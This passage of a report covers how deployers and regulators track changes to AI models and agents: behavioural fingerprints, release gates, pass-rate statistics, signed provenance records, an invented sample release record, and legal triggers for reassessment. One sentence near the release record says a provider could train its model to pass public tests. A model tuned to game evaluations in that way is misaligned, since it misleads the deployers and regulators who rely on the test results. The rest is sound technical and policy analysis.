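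*AgentAssay* (2026) shows how a fingerprint can work in practice. It reduces each run of an agent to 14 numbers that reflect such things as its use of tools, the depth of its reasoning and the structure of its output. To compare a baseline version with a candidate, it uses Hotelling's *T*² test. In the standard form of that test, with *m* baseline runs and *n* candidate runs:

*T*² = [*mn*/(*m* + *n*)] · *d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*d*

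Here *d* is the difference between the two average fingerprints, and *S* describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A shift gets more weight if it goes against the way the numbers usually vary.

A simplified fingerprint might have two numbers, the count of tool calls and the length of the reply, measured over 20 runs of each version. Suppose the average count rises by half a standard deviation and the average length falls by the same amount. Neither change is significant alone. If the two numbers are normally unrelated, *T*² is 5, below the 5% threshold of about 6.7. If runs with more tool calls nearly always have longer replies (a correlation of 0.9), *T*² is 50, which is strong evidence that the agent works differently between the two versions.

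A failed fingerprint test isn't evidence that the agent works worse. An update that gets the same results in half as many steps would fail. The test could also miss an error, such as a refund to the wrong customer, if the agent followed its usual procedure. Somebody would also have to decide how large a shift in the fingerprint calls for a new major or minor version number.

Fingerprints seem better suited to identifying a model than to showing compatibility. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) uses them to check which model is behind a coding agent. Its three pairs of tasks test how the agent verifies its own change, how it reacts to a temporary test failure, and what it does when the user's specification conflicts with an outdated test. Two agents can differ in these ways even when they write the same correct code. A new harness might also change these habits, so a mismatch alone wouldn't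 prove that someone had swapped the model.

Commercial platforms already version the parts of an agent that the deployer controls. In Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning*, a developer edits a live version and saves named versions whose configuration can't change. An alias such as "production" points to one of the saved versions, and the developer can point it back to an earlier one if an update goes wrong. A saved version identifies the configuration exactly, but the agent can still change if the configuration refers to its model by an alias that can be moved to a different model. AWS recommends combining versions with behavioural baselines and releasing each change to a limited group of users first.

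### Deployer contracts and release gates

Chishti and colleagues propose that each deployer write its own contract for the model. In their example, the contract for an assistant that writes backend code might require more than 95% of its database code to pass a set of tests, all of its JSON output to be valid, and none of its code to violate security rules. The deployer groups test prompts by type of risk, runs each several times, and logs the results with the model's name and the time. If any group misses its threshold, a "compatibility gate" blocks the update until someone reviews it. The deployer can then rewrite the prompts, change the workflow, or fall back on another model.

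Separate thresholds, like the slices in Ma and colleagues' regression tests, stop a gain in one group from hiding a loss in another. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) make a related argument about deployed models in general: a severe harm should be treated as a limit the system must stay within, rather than weighed against other benefits.

The evidence for the gates comes from the 25-prompt manual test of Claude models described earlier. Scoring each group separately revealed format failures that an average might have hidden. But no deployer used a gate to accept or refuse a real update. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and list calibrating them as an open problem.

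One of their results shows why calibration matters. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest that the provider made a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could easily explain the result. A model that succeeds 80% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. No number of passes can establish a failure rate of zero, but a deployer could be 95% confident that the rate is below 5% after 59 passes without a failure, or below 1% after 299.

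Gates can also be too strict. Suppose a model's true success rate is 97% and the contract requires more than 95% on 100 independent cases. The model will fail the gate about 18% of the time, although it meets the standard. Sheng and Lu found that no single signal identifies the cases most likely to break, and that combining signals rarely beat the best individual one, so deployers may struggle to save money by testing only those cases.

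*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar routine for industrial plants. Operators pin the model's name and log it with every decision. At each update, they replay recorded faults and accept the new model if a separate validator approves its actions, even if the model's wording has changed. The tutorial treats the output format as a fixed contract because format failures are more likely than a decline in reasoning and easier to detect.

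*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter rule. When a provider releases a new model version, the deployer immediately suspends the affected agent, discards its old behavioural baseline and reinstates it only after it passes a new validation. Agents in the top two risk tiers can't get an exemption. The rule makes sense where a wrong action could do serious harm, but it relies on the provider's label, so it could take an agent out of service for a harmless release and do nothing when the provider changes a model without relabelling it.

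A testing gate can't block a silent change, because the provider is already serving the altered model when the tests run. The deployer can only react, though it can do so sooner if outside monitoring prompts it to test. Even a planned update needs care after it passes the gate. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that a release can reach agents midway through their work, which could produce the same kind of mismatch as an updated MCP server.

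With a gate, the deployer relies on its own evidence instead of trusting the provider's version number. The deployer still needs a reliable name for the model, because test results are of little use if it can't tell which model they belong to.

### Signed files and provenance records

To sign a release, a provider computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are the ones the provider signed. A provenance record adds signed details of how the files were produced, such as the source code and build system used.

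For fine-tuned models, a provenance record could include information that names and model cards often omit. The shop in the earlier example listed "example/base-7b" as its base model. A signed record could have included the commit, 3a9f, so that anyone who found the model in June could tell it came from the weights published before the May revision.

The security of a signature rests on cryptography more than on trials, and a signature shows only who published which files. A signed release can still break every client or be malicious. In 2018, an update to the npm package event-stream tried to steal cryptocurrency from the users of one client. The original maintainer had handed publishing rights to the attacker, who could therefore have signed the release properly. Lam and colleagues suggest that published records could include information about developers' identities and reputations to make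 such attacks harder.

A signature is also less useful for a hosted model, because clients have no files to check. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the software they have loaded. Such a statement could link a reply to a particular set of weights, provided the client trusts the processor's manufacturer and knows which hash to expect.

### An illustrative release record

The record below combines several of these ideas for a hosted model. It is invented, including all the names and numbers.

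```json
{
  "model": "model-x-2026-12-01",
  "replaces": "model-x-2026-09-01",
  "weights_hash": "5be1...09c9",
  "serving_builds": ["srv-418", "srv-421"],
  "interface": {
    "version": "3.2.0",
    "computed_by": "schema-diff 1.4",
    "incompatible_changes": []
  },
  "behaviour": [
    {
      "tests": "json-output-v6",
      "cases": 2000,
      "passed_before": 1982,
      "passed_now": 1988,
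      "newly_failing": 11
    },
    {
      "tests": "refund-questions-v2",
      "cases": 500,
      "passed_before": 470,
      "passed_now": 481,
      "newly_failing": 14
    }
  ],
  "reasons": ["Retrained to stop revealing addresses"],
  "not_tested": ["fine-tuned copies", "long agent sessions"],
  "available_until": "2027-12-01",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

Clients can rely on the version number here only for the interface, and the test results cover behaviour. A shop that uses the model to answer refund questions would see that the pass rate had risen from 94.0% to 96.2%, but also that 14 of the 470 questions the old model handled correctly (3%) now fail. It might then test its own prompts, while a client that needs only valid JSON might accept the update. The list of what the provider didn't test matters almost as much, because owners of fine-tuned models can see from it that the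 results don't apply to their models.

Clients could check only part of the record. They could verify the signature, compare the two interfaces and rerun the tests if the provider published them, but they would need something like the signed hardware statement to verify the weights hash. Findings from outside monitors might sometimes contradict the record. Leshin and colleagues already publish their monitor's findings on a website called Stability Arena.

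A provider could train its model to pass public tests. Reporting every serving build might also produce more records than anyone would read, if builds change as often as the configuration codes from OpenAI's API.

### When the law requires fresh scrutiny

Regulators have a similar problem when a provider changes a system after either of them has assessed it. None of the three sets of rules below uses the provider's version number as the trigger.

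| Rules | What calls for fresh scrutiny | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A change outside the original assessment that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | New conformity assessment |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cleared devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it | New submission |
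| California's SB 53, frontier models | Deployment of a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one | New transparency report |

The EU AI Act calls the change in the first row a "substantial modification". Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, which the Act classes as high-risk. If the provider retrains the system and its accuracy falls below what the Act requires, it may need a new assessment even if the provider only moves from version 3.1 to 3.2. A version 4 that only redesigned the screen wouldn't need one. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment.

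The EU AI Act uses version labels to identify systems, requiring technical documentation to state the version and how it relates to earlier ones. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a company may have to take on the provider's obligations if it modifies a high-risk system it deploys.

These rules are still largely untested. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation delaying the high-risk obligations entered into force on 27 July 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* noted that the EU's AI Office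 was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, so providers had little official help in deciding how much a system's behaviour could change before it needed a new assessment.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold is easier to apply than a judgement about behaviour, but a brief fine-tuning run can weaken a model's safeguards while staying far below it.

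The FDA's predetermined change control plans come closest to a release gate. Congress authorised them in 2022, and the FDA's December 2024 guidance explains how they work for devices that use AI. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes as the plan describes without a new submission. For example, the plan for a program that finds fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on new images if accuracy stays above a stated level on a fixed set of tests. The plan would not cover extending the program to find tumours.

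A regulator reviews the tests and thresholds before the change, which neither SemVer nor a deployer's private gate requires. Version labels matter mainly for tracing devices. Under US rules on device identification, a manufacturer must assign a new identifier when a change results in a new "version or model". But the rules define that phrase to allow variation "within limits set by the labeler", usually the manufacturer, so the label still depends partly on the manufacturer's choices.

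SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers more discretion because it doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modified model needs a new report. A developer could use its version label as the trigger by publishing a report for every new snapshot name, but the law doesn't require that. When OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 without renaming it, the unchanged name didn't determine whether a new report was due.

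The laws also cover different layers. The EU and FDA rules regulate whole systems and devices, so a change to a system prompt or to the tools around a model can count under them. SB 53's reporting duty refers to the model, so a change to the harness alone, like those that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, would probably not require a new report.
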